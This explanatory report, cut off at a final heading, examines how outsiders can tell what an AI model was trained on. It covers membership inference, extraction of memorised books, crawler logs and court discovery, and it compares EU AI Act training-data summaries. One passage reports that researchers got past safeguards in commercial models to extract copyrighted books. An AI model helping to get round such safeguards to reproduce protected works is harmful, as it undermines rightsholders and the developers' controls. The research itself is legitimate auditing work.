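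Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, reviewed eight earlier benchmarks and found that only one had explicitly matched its two groups of texts, by meaning rather than wording. Their own benchmark uses nine kinds of data from OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the makers of Olmo 3. They matched the groups in vocabulary, and in quality and date where they could. A classifier that saw only the words then scored 0.50, the same as guessing, as it should when the groups are matched. Of 18 membership tests, two tied for the best average score, 0.68, and one of them was the simple division by compressed size. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, scores moved by as much as 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 gap between guessing and the best average on matched groups.

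Researchers may have only been using weak tests, so *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tried one of the strongest. It compares the target model with many reference models, some trained with the text and some without. The team trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters, and typically used 128 reference models for each attack. The attack clearly beat guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. It reached 0.797 for a model trained on its data ten times over.

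Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well cheaper tests can do in the same setting. An outsider couldn't run their test on a frontier model, since they would need the developer's training setup and the money to repeat the training many times.

Banaei and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment so far. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random to add to the training data. They then repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's pre-training on a one-billion-parameter model. The original model, which the Allen Institute for AI had already released, served as the control without the added documents.

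Training left a trace in the model. In 85.4% of pairs, a new document inserted once into the training data gained more probability than its partner, which was left out. But the gain varied so much between documents that a single threshold identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones at a 1% false positive rate, and a refined score identified 8.8%. Banaei and colleagues got these results by comparing against an almost identical model, which an outsider would not have. Without any reference model, no score identified more than 1.6%.

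Some texts are easier to detect. With a threshold set just for posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, which are short and formulaic, the test caught 52% of them. Repetition also made detection easier, and the test caught 79% of the papers that the team had inserted eight times, although that estimate is based on only about 100 pairs.

Auditors improve their chances most by testing many texts together. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had argued that membership tests work on language models only when the auditor presents many documents at once. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to detect the training four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. WardTalk's owner, with thousands of posts, would therefore have a far better chance of detecting training than a nurse with one post.

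The owner would need comparable posts to test against, though. When Banaei and colleagues compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 scientific papers that the model had not been trained on, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not fix this, because the error comes from comparing different kinds of text.

### The missing comparison

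Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that because of this problem, ordinary membership tests cannot prove that a commercial model was trained on a particular text. To make a convincing case, the text's owner must show that the test result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the text. That requires knowing how the same model would behave without it, but an outsider cannot retrain the model and usually has no list of texts that the developer left out.

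Texts written after a model's reported knowledge cutoff are a flawed comparison for earlier ones because they differ in topic and style. Some may also be in the training data, since developers such as OpenAI acknowledge that it may include later material. The owner of a set of texts could compare those from just before and just after the cutoff, but the developer may have stopped collecting from that source much earlier. In Olmo 3's data, the arXiv papers end 20 months before the web pages, so a test on arXiv papers from just before the cutoff would find nothing, even though arXiv was a source.

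Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can favor a published text over its unpublished drafts without having trained on that text, even if the writer knows that no crawler ever saw the drafts. Publication also changes the rest of the web, which the model trains on. In their thought experiment, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have written about Leo Osborne. A model that trained on none of her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia are full of the published name.

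Near-copies cause a related problem. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagined an auditor presenting a membership test to a jury. The developer could discredit the test by showing that it also flags close neighbours of the training records. Duan and colleagues found the opposite error in language models. When they altered a few tokens of a training text, the tests confidently classified it as new. A developer could therefore escape detection by accident if it trained on a slightly different edition from the one the auditor tests.

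The argument means that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of a false accusation, and the Stack Exchange comparison shows that the risk can be close to 100%. Some membership tests may still be useful, because a civil court may accept evidence with no exact error rate.

Owners can avoid the problem if they prepare in advance. WardTalk's owner could draw one code at random from 10,000, hide it in the forum's pages, and later rank all 10,000 by the probability Larkfield's model assigns them. If the model never saw the hidden code, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top *k* is at most *k*/10,000. Treating a place in the top 100 as evidence of training would therefore have a false positive rate of at most 1%, and requiring first place would reduce that to at most 0.01%. The test requires no retraining, but the owner has to plant the code before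 the crawler arrives, and a developer's filters may remove it.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) points out that many datasets already contain suitable codes, such as the cryptographic hashes (long strings computed from a file) that programmers post and the shortened links that forum users post. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format and check whether the model assigns higher probability to the real ones. On Pythia and OLMo models, whose data is public, this method identified training datasets without a false positive. It is the most practical method for models that already exist, but a hash for a popular file may appear on hundreds of pages, so an auditor would have to choose strings that appear only in the suspect dataset.

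Owners can also watermark their text by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key, then check whether a model's output favours the same words. Zhang and colleagues report that this works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. One owner's text may make up that much of a small fine-tuning dataset, but no single publisher supplies 5% of a frontier model's pre-training data.

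### Getting a book back out

Extraction avoids the need for comparison texts. If a model produces several pages of a novel word for word, coincidence isn't a serious explanation.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 individual tokens, so it is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, the whole passage would have a chance of only 0.5%. The team counted anything above 0.1% as extraction.

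Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and of *1984*. Cooper and colleagues used it to generate an almost perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from only its first few words.

The table compares that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. Both books are in Books3, the pirated collection that all three models were trained on. Each figure is the share of the book that falls within passages the model would reproduce at least 1% of the time.

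| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books, but these don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. In their best runs, they recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They also recovered almost all of *1984* from Claude. Most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. The researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in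 Gemini or Grok. Developers have since replaced all four models.

Such a result proves that the passage was in the training data. Both teams checked this with books published too recently to be in the models' training data. Ahmed and colleagues extracted nothing from a novel published in July 2025. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama on a 2025 novel and could extract only the copyright notice and popular quotations. For the rest of the book, the most likely continuation had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

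Extracting a passage from a model doesn't prove where the model learned it. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. All four were well-known quotations, including lines from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other pages. Extraction also can't show whether a model was trained on a licensed e-book or a pirated one. A summary is much weaker evidence than a quotation. Some authors who sued OpenAI relied on ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model could learn the plot from Wikipedia.

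Failing to extract a text does not show whether the developer trained on it. Pythia's developers trained it on both novels in the table, but hardly any of either can be extracted. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, usually text that appears many times. A commercial model may also refuse to reproduce a text. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of Harry Potter's first chapter, and Ahmed and colleagues note that this shows only that their method failed in that case.

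A membership test can identify training texts that are very hard to extract from the model. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

### Evidence outside the model

A website's server normally logs the time of each request, the page requested and the name the visitor gives. WardTalk's owner could search the log for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, to see which posts it copied and when. Any visitor can give that name, so the owner should also check the request's network address.

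A forum's server log can show that a developer's crawler collected its pages, but not that a model was trained on them, since the developer's filters may discard most of what it crawls. A log with no visits from the crawler does not rule out training either, because the developer may have obtained the posts through Common Crawl, a purchased archive or another site that copied them. Only the forum's owner has the log, if they kept it, so a nurse who posted there would have to ask the owner for it.

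Researchers can trace a model's output to an open corpus with an index that finds any sequence of words in it. Shi and colleagues used one called infini-gram to check that their outside texts had little overlap with OLMo 2's training data. This kind of search shows whether the developer used an exact text, but only if the training data is public. Otherwise, researchers have to search a substitute collection of text. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got an earlier version of ChatGPT to output training data, then confirmed it by finding exact matches of at least 50 tokens in text that OpenAI had probably used. A match shows that the passage was available to collect, but not which copy the company took.

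In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, so court discovery can reach the training records themselves. So far, discovery has revealed more about books than any test of a model has. Ahmed and colleagues observe that in the first two US rulings on training language models, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, neither group of plaintiffs had demonstrated substantial extraction. Yet the *Bartz* ruling of June 2025 describes how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and also bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Anthropic's system cards had described nothing so specific. The ruling also makes the phrase "physical texts" in Anthropic's privacy notice easier to understand.

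Discovery also leaves gaps. The ruling separates the books Anthropic kept in its library from those it chose for training, so a book in the library was not necessarily used to train a model. Confidentiality orders keep most of the documents from the public. A case also covers only the works and models in dispute, takes years, and may end in a settlement before much evidence comes out.

### What each method requires

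Most membership research assumes that the auditor can obtain the probability the model assigns to every token in any text they choose. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with downloadable weights. Ahmed and colleagues did not have them for the four commercial models, and say that users of such models typically don't. The standard tests therefore can't be used on the models whose developers disclose least.

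| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test on one text | Token probabilities, similar unused texts and a close reference model | Weak evidence that the text was in the data |
| Membership test on a collection | The same, for dozens of texts or more | The developer probably used the collection |
| Planted or natural codes | Token probabilities and codes that appear nowhere else | The developer used the pages, with a known error rate |
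| Watermark | The model's output and a large share of marked text | The developer used the marked text |
| Extraction | Ordinary access and a copy of the work | The passage was in the data, from some source |
| Crawler logs | The site owner's records | A crawler copied the page |
| Search of an open corpus | The corpus and a passage to look for | The passage was in that corpus |
| Court discovery | A lawsuit that gets far enough | What the developer's own records contain |

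A developer could remove one obstacle by giving selected auditors token probabilities, but the auditors would still lack comparison texts. Sharing the probabilities would not directly reveal the developer's sources, though it might help competitors copy the model.

### How far this replaces disclosure

These methods can sometimes show that a developer used a particular work, most often a famous one that appears in many copies. An obscure author has little chance of finding out this way. *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, but its author, Richard Kadrey, could not have learned that from the model.

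Tests of a model can't establish how much of its training data came from each source. In two corpora that Larkfield might have built, users' conversations made up 9% and 0.1% of the tokens, and a good test on a large batch of conversations could come back positive for both. The strength of the signal is a poor guide to the share. Banaei and colleagues found that the signal grew in proportion to how often they repeated a document and faded as training continued. Scientific papers they never inserted also became more predictable, because the model had trained on similar papers, and this gain was larger than the extra gain from inserting a paper once.

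Outsiders also cannot establish that something was absent from the training data. Someone who wants to know that a model was not trained on their medical posts, or on a test's answers, needs a complete record of the data or a reliable statement from a person who has seen it.

Disclosure also improves the tests. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs of documents when they had the ideal comparison model, 14 with one that the Allen Institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with only an earlier version of the same model. Frontier developers publish none of these comparison models. If Meta had not named Books3, a reader of the table might have concluded from the blank result for *Sandman Slim* that Meta never used the book.

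## What does EU law require developers to publish?

Since 2 August 2025, any company that brings a new general-purpose AI model to the EU market has had to publish a summary of the model's training data. The duty comes from Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published an official form for the summary nine days before the duty began, whereas California's law on training data has no official form.

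Under Article 53(1)(d), the summary must be "sufficiently detailed". Lawmakers explained the phrase in Recital 107, part of the Act's preamble, which creates no duties but guides regulators and courts. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". For example, a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) might list its main datasets and describe the rest in prose. The summary should also protect trade secrets, yet help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. These aims conflict, because an author who wants to enforce a copyright needs to know whether a particular book is in the data.

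The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists several groups that the summary should serve besides copyright holders. People whose personal data is in the corpus can learn where that data came from. Companies that build products on the model can judge how varied its training data was, and researchers can study its limits. Users and competitors can find out whether the provider trained on its customers' data or on another company's model.

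The summary must cover every stage of training and every kind of source, whether or not copyright protects the material. It does not cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them. Providers of free and open-source models must also publish one.

### The template, field by field

In the first part of the template, the provider gives its name, the exact model version, the EU release date, and any earlier model that this one was built from. It then ticks a size range for each type of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens and a corpus a thousandth as large would get the same tick. The middle range spans a factor of 1,000 for images and 100 for audio and video. The provider also describes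 the types of content and the languages, and gives the month it last collected any data. That month is more useful to an auditor than a knowledge cutoff, which may be earlier.

The second part covers the sources:

- Public datasets that anyone can download free of charge. The provider names and links to each "large" one and describes the others in general terms.
- Data licensed from rightsholders or their representatives. The provider states only that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.
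- Private datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers. The provider names the main ones if they are already publicly known, and otherwise describes their content.
- Pages that the provider crawled or paid someone to crawl. It names its crawlers, explains their purpose and how they treat paywalls and robots.txt, gives the first and last month of collection, describes the kinds of site, and lists the main domain names.
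- User data. The provider answers yes or no for conversations with its AI models, and again for its other products, and describes the products involved.
- Synthetic data. The provider names any models on the market that wrote it, and gives information about any others, including its own unreleased models.
- Anything else, such as books the provider scanned or datasets that it paid people to label.

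Contractors' labelling work belongs under the last heading, so the template gave Anthropic no reason to drop contractors from its system cards.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used, so a provider can have at most 33 large text datasets. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04% of Olmo 3's mix, so a company with the same mix would not have to name them.

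For crawled pages, the provider must rank domains by how much content it took from each and list the top 10%. A large company that had itself crawled the 15 million websites in C4, Google's 2019 web corpus, would have to list about 1.5 million of them, including Simon Willison's personal site, which ranked 106,649th. Small and medium-sized firms must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A small firm that had crawled the same websites would have to list only 1,000, so Willison's site would not be on its list.

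Ready-made collections such as Common Crawl count as public datasets, so the domain rule does not apply to them. How much people can learn about their own work therefore depends on how the provider obtained it. The table shows what the invented company Larkfield would have to publish about posts from the invented nurses' forum WardTalk.

| How Larkfield got the posts | What it would have to publish about them |
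|---|---|
| Its own crawler copied them | WardTalk's web address, in the list of domains |
| It took them from Common Crawl | Common Crawl's name and a link |
| It downloaded a free archive of the forum | A general description of its smaller public datasets |
| It licensed them from the forum's owner | That it licensed some text |
| It bought them from a broker with no licence from the rightsholders | A general description, or the dataset's name if that is publicly known |

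The third row assumes that Larkfield took about 5 trillion tokens of text from public datasets. It would then have to name only the datasets with more than 150 billion tokens, so it would not have to name the WardTalk archive, which has 2.5 billion. A nurse would learn the most if Larkfield had scraped the forum and the least if it had paid for a licence.

In the third part, the provider explains which forms of copyright opt-out it honours and how. EU copyright law lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (analysing them by computer), unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that right.

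The provider also describes in general terms how it uses keyword lists or classifiers to remove illegal content, such as child abuse images. It does not have to report how well the removal worked, although LAION-5B still contained abuse images after LAION had filtered it. This field does not cover filtering meant to change what a model can do, so Moonshot, for example, would not have to list its removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

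A provider that completed every field would answer the four questions about users, contractors, third parties and the age of the web pages that readers can no longer answer from Anthropic's shorter list. Readers would usually also learn which models wrote the synthetic data. But the European Commission expressly does not require providers to disclose the mix of training data. Providers also do not have to separate the stages of training, list individual works, or give the terms of their licences.

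### A separate document from the system card

Article 53 does not require a provider to put these details in a system card. A company can therefore include only one sentence about training data in the card without breaching this duty, as long as its summary is complete. Even a detailed card does not replace the summary. In the summary's field for the model's name, the provider links to other public documentation, "such as the model card", if it has any.

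The provider must publish the summary by the day it releases the model in the EU. The summary must be easy to find on the provider's website and accompany the model wherever else the provider distributes it. If the provider trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The duty also covers a model offered only inside the provider's own chatbot, because that counts as placing the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

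Several models can share a summary if its content would be the same for each. If a provider builds a new version of a model already on the market, the new summary need only cover the added data and link to the original's summary. Google's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash refers readers to an older model for its training data, which would not meet this requirement if Google had used new post-training data.

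### What regulators and business customers can see

Providers must also keep more detailed technical documentation that the public does not see. Article 53(1)(a) requires them to give it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *Annex XI* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) sets the minimum content, which includes the training data's type and provenance, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data.

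Companies that want to build the model into their own products get a shorter version under Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII. It covers the data's type, provenance and curation, but not its quantity. Regulators must keep the documentation they receive confidential, including any trade secrets in it. Open-source providers don't have to produce either set of records unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. For a small open model, the public summary may be the only account of the data that the Act requires.

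The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. Unlike the template, the Code is voluntary, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The Code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which combines the contents of Annexes XI and XII and marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of this information but doesn't require them to.

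By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, including the transparency chapter. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency rules. Meta refused to sign. News reports in 2026 of more than 180 signatories are about a different code, which covers labelling AI-generated content.

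### Deadlines, fines and checks

The duty to publish a summary took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began, such as Claude 4, Llama 4 and Grok 3. If some information about an older model can't be recovered, or would take disproportionate effort to recover, they may leave it out and explain why. The grace period could also leave gaps in the summaries of newer models. If a company fine-tunes a model from early 2025 and summarizes only the added data, readers may have to wait until 2027 for a summary of the original model's data.

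A provider that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand documents, test the model and order the provider to make changes. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the office can also have a model taken off the market.

The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. It will not check whether a particular work was in the training data, and it leaves the lawfulness of data collection to copyright and data protection law. It could still catch some false summaries. If a provider's summary denied using customers' conversations but its technical documentation listed them, the AI Office could compare the two, which the public cannot do.

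Copyright holders have to prove in court that a provider used their work, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes. A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows how hard that can be. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about both the chatbot's answers and the model's training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. It accepted that the chatbot had presumably used them to answer users' questions. The opinion does not bind the Court. The case reached the Court in April 2025, before any summary was due, and a list of crawled domains might have given the publisher a better starting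 point.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security and outside testing. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not reply.

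The problem was widespread. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had found that no provider listed the domains it crawled. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over a summary. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

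Outsiders can now prompt an investigation. Gao describes a tool that lets any person or organisation report a suspected breach to the AI Office. A nurse who found no summary for Larkfield's model, for example, could use it. Gao also describes a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers, such as an employee who knew that the summary was false.

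Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule. The duty to publish a summary seems unchanged.

Changes to copyright law may matter more. In March the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The Commission then held a consultation on copyright, including in AI, which closed on 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

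### Is the template detailed enough?

Open Future, a European think tank that had drafted its own template with the Mozilla Foundation, thought the official template was too weak. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso objects to the broad size ranges, the limited disclosure of licensed data and the extra two years for older models. She also warns that companies may use stock phrases when asked for only general descriptions of filtering. A company could comply by writing that it used "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms".

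Warso's most technical complaint concerns the domain list. Open Future had proposed a separate list for each type of data, with each domain's weight. The Commission instead asks for the top 10% of domains "in a representative manner across all modalities", which a provider could read as permission to publish one combined list. Warso fears that text-heavy sites would then crowd out the main sources of images and video. If the provider measured content in bytes, video sites would be more likely to crowd out text, because video files are much larger. A provider could therefore choose the measure that reveals less.

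Advocates for rightsholders wanted a list of works. CSPLA (2024), a report from the council that advises France's culture ministry on copyright, argued that the Act did not rule out a list of the protected content a provider had used. The European Commission decided that such a list would go beyond a "summary". It recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected content from a domain that is not on the published list. Providers can refuse. A novelist whose book entered the training data through a pirated collection may also have no domain to ask about.

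The Law Society of Ireland warns that naming categories and sources of data may expose providers to legal claims. The warning has some basis, since the writers who sued Meta relied on its paper naming Books3. But the template's 3% threshold for naming datasets gives providers considerable protection. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA model reports that Books3 and a collection of out-of-copyright works together made up 85 of about 4,750 gigabytes of training data, or 1.8%, so Meta could have left Books3 unnamed under the template.

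The Commission defends the template as a balance between the rights of outsiders and trade secrets. The template requires the most detail about public datasets, because they are already public, and keeps the data mix and curation methods confidential. Keeping the mix confidential is reasonable, because developers such as the Olmo team spend a lot of computing power working it out.

The Commission's case for requiring so little disclosure about licensed data is weaker. It reasons that rightsholders are parties to the contracts and so already know about them. A publisher that signed a contract with the provider does know, but the people who wrote the material often don't. For example, Larkfield's licence is with WardTalk's owner, and the nurses who wrote the posts may never have heard of it.

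## Do the EU summaries supply what the system cards leave out?

The EU summaries contain much more about training data than the system cards do, though less than the EU template requires. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has 23 words on the subject, while OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. Anthropic published a summary of similar length for Claude Opus 5. The table compares each summary with the training-data passage in the same model's system card.

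| Subject | Opus 5 card | Opus 5 summary | Astra card | Astra summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Not given | Over 10 trillion tokens | Not given | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Other media | Not given | Over 1 billion images | Not given | Over 1 billion images; over 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Named public datasets | None | Common Crawl | None | Common Crawl |
| Licensed data | Possibly "private datasets" | Yes | Not mentioned | "Other", with a note on partnerships |
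| Other third-party data | Possibly "private datasets" | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Crawler | ClaudeBot | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 | Not named | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Latest date | Knowledge cutoff of May 2026 | Data collected up to July 2026 | None | Data collected up to 6 August 2026 |
| Websites crawled | None named | Kinds of site | None named | Kinds of site |
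| User data | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | "No" for the model, "yes" for other products |
| Synthetic data | From "other models" | From three kinds of model, some unreleased | Not mentioned | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models |
| Paid workers | Not in the list | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Vendors and professionals |
| Filtering | Deduplication and classification | Measures against illegal content | Reduces personal information | Also covers quality, duplicates, piracy sites and illegal content |

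Google has published a summary for Gemini 3 Pro. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compared 11 early summaries and found that Google declared more than 10 trillion tokens of text, along with images, audio and video. Hugging Face selected the same text range for SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, so the range no longer separates small models from the largest ones. Google's summary has less to add than the other two, because the Gemini 3 Pro card already lists types of source. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes part of that list, including data from Google's business operations and workforce, and argues that such passages still fall short of the template.

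### What comes back for Claude

The Opus 5 summary answers three of the four questions that Anthropic's shorter list left open, those about users, third parties and the age of the web pages. It does not answer the question about contractors.

In its summary for Opus 5, Anthropic answers "yes" when asked whether it trained on conversations with its models and whether it used data from its other products. It says it may use chats and coding sessions when a user sends feedback, reports a bug or otherwise allows it. This confirms what readers could previously only infer from Anthropic's other web pages. The summary doesn't mention conversations flagged for breaking Anthropic's usage policy, which the company's privacy notice lists as possible training data. Anthropic has also published summaries for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and the template has the same yes-or-no questions for every model, so people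 who opted in can check the answers for those models too.

The summary is slightly more specific about third parties than the old wording. Anthropic states that it has licensed text and images from rightsholders, and that it has also obtained private datasets from others without such a licence. It describes these private datasets only as "covering diverse domains and content types", which would fit almost any collection.

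Anthropic's EU summary does not bring back the mention of contractors. Their work belongs in the template's field for other sources, but Anthropic mentions only "acquired physical texts" there. The nearest hint is a reference elsewhere to "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could have come from people or models. OpenAI used the field for other sources to explain that it had worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work.

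Anthropic mentions one new source, saying that it may use data from its employees' work with internal versions of its models. This is more informative than the older cards' phrase about data "generated internally", but it probably covers only part of that data.

Anthropic's EU summaries do not cover the models whose system cards give the longer list of sources. *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a list kept by researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, shows summaries for Mythos Preview and later models, which have the shorter cards, but none for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. This pattern fits the idea that Anthropic rewrote the passage in its cards to match the EU's categories.

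### What neither company names

Neither company names any website it crawled, although the template requires large providers to list the top 10% of domains. Anthropic lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation and document sharing, and says the addresses include ones ending in .com, .org and .net. OpenAI's list is similar and includes patents, legal resources and "community and general-interest sites". That last phrase could describe any forum, so the owner of WardTalk, the invented nurses' forum, can't tell from it whether WardTalk was crawled.

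Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the ambiguities Warso criticised in this field had also caused confusion elsewhere. They could explain why two companies drew up their lists differently, but not why a list has no domains in it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows for justified gaps, but that doesn't explain the missing domains either, since Opus 5 and Astra are both too new to qualify.

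Both companies name Common Crawl without stating which releases they used. Common Crawl publishes an index of its pages, so WardTalk's owner could check whether the forum is in the archive, but not whether it is in the part that Anthropic or OpenAI took.

The companies disclose different amounts about how they treat Common Crawl's copies of sites that block their crawlers. OpenAI writes that it also applies robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public web datasets, where it can find such rules. Anthropic describes only how ClaudeBot behaves, so a site owner who has blocked ClaudeBot can't tell from the summary whether Anthropic removes copies of the site that came through Common Crawl.

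The summaries add little to the safety claims that the two companies base on training data. OpenAI does not describe the change in Astra's pre-training data in its summary either, and the template doesn't require it to.

### Answers that are hard to compare

The template is meant to make summaries comparable, but Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have read some of its questions differently. OpenAI ticked "no" to whether it trained Astra on users' interactions with "the AI model". It ticked "yes" to the same question about its other services and products, and named ChatGPT and Codex, which people use to interact with OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have taken "the AI model" to mean Astra itself, which had no public users before its release. Opus 5 was also a new model, yet Anthropic ticked "yes" to both questions. Maynard took the same pair of answers for the earlier GPT-5.5 to mean that OpenAI had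 not used logs of conversations with the model. That reading is hard to defend for Astra, because OpenAI writes that it may train Astra on "interactions" with ChatGPT and Codex.

Recordings cause a similar problem. Anthropic marks audio and video as not applicable, but it lists speech-to-text models among the sources of its synthetic data. These models transcribe recordings, so Opus 5 probably learned from transcripts. OpenAI ticks audio and video and explains that it used some of this material as transcripts or captions. A podcaster reading both summaries might wrongly conclude that only OpenAI used podcasts.

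OpenAI gives the start of its crawling as about March 2013, but the company was founded in December 2015. It may have included pages that someone else collected, or given the age of the oldest pages. Anthropic's start date of March 2024 is more plausible as the date when ClaudeBot began collecting pages, though the pages themselves could be much older.

On licensed data, OpenAI ticks "Other" instead of "yes" or "no". No other yes-or-no question in its summary has that option. OpenAI explains that its partnerships may include the right to show a partner's content to users, access to unpublished archives, or both. A publisher's staff writer couldn't tell from this whether OpenAI pays for training data as such.

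OpenAI's answer on synthetic data is clearer than Anthropic's. OpenAI names three of its own models, though it leaves other internal and third-party models unnamed. Anthropic gives types of model, such as "large language models", and adds that some of its own unreleased models contributed. Traits may pass between models that share a base, so an auditor would have a better idea of where to start with Astra than with Opus 5. Anthropic's summary also leaves open whether Mythos 5, which is much better at hacking, wrote any of Opus 5's training data.

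OpenAI also states that its disclosures apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". It could not have known in September what data those releases would use, and the template requires a provider to update the summary if it trains the model on new data.

### How researchers grade the summaries

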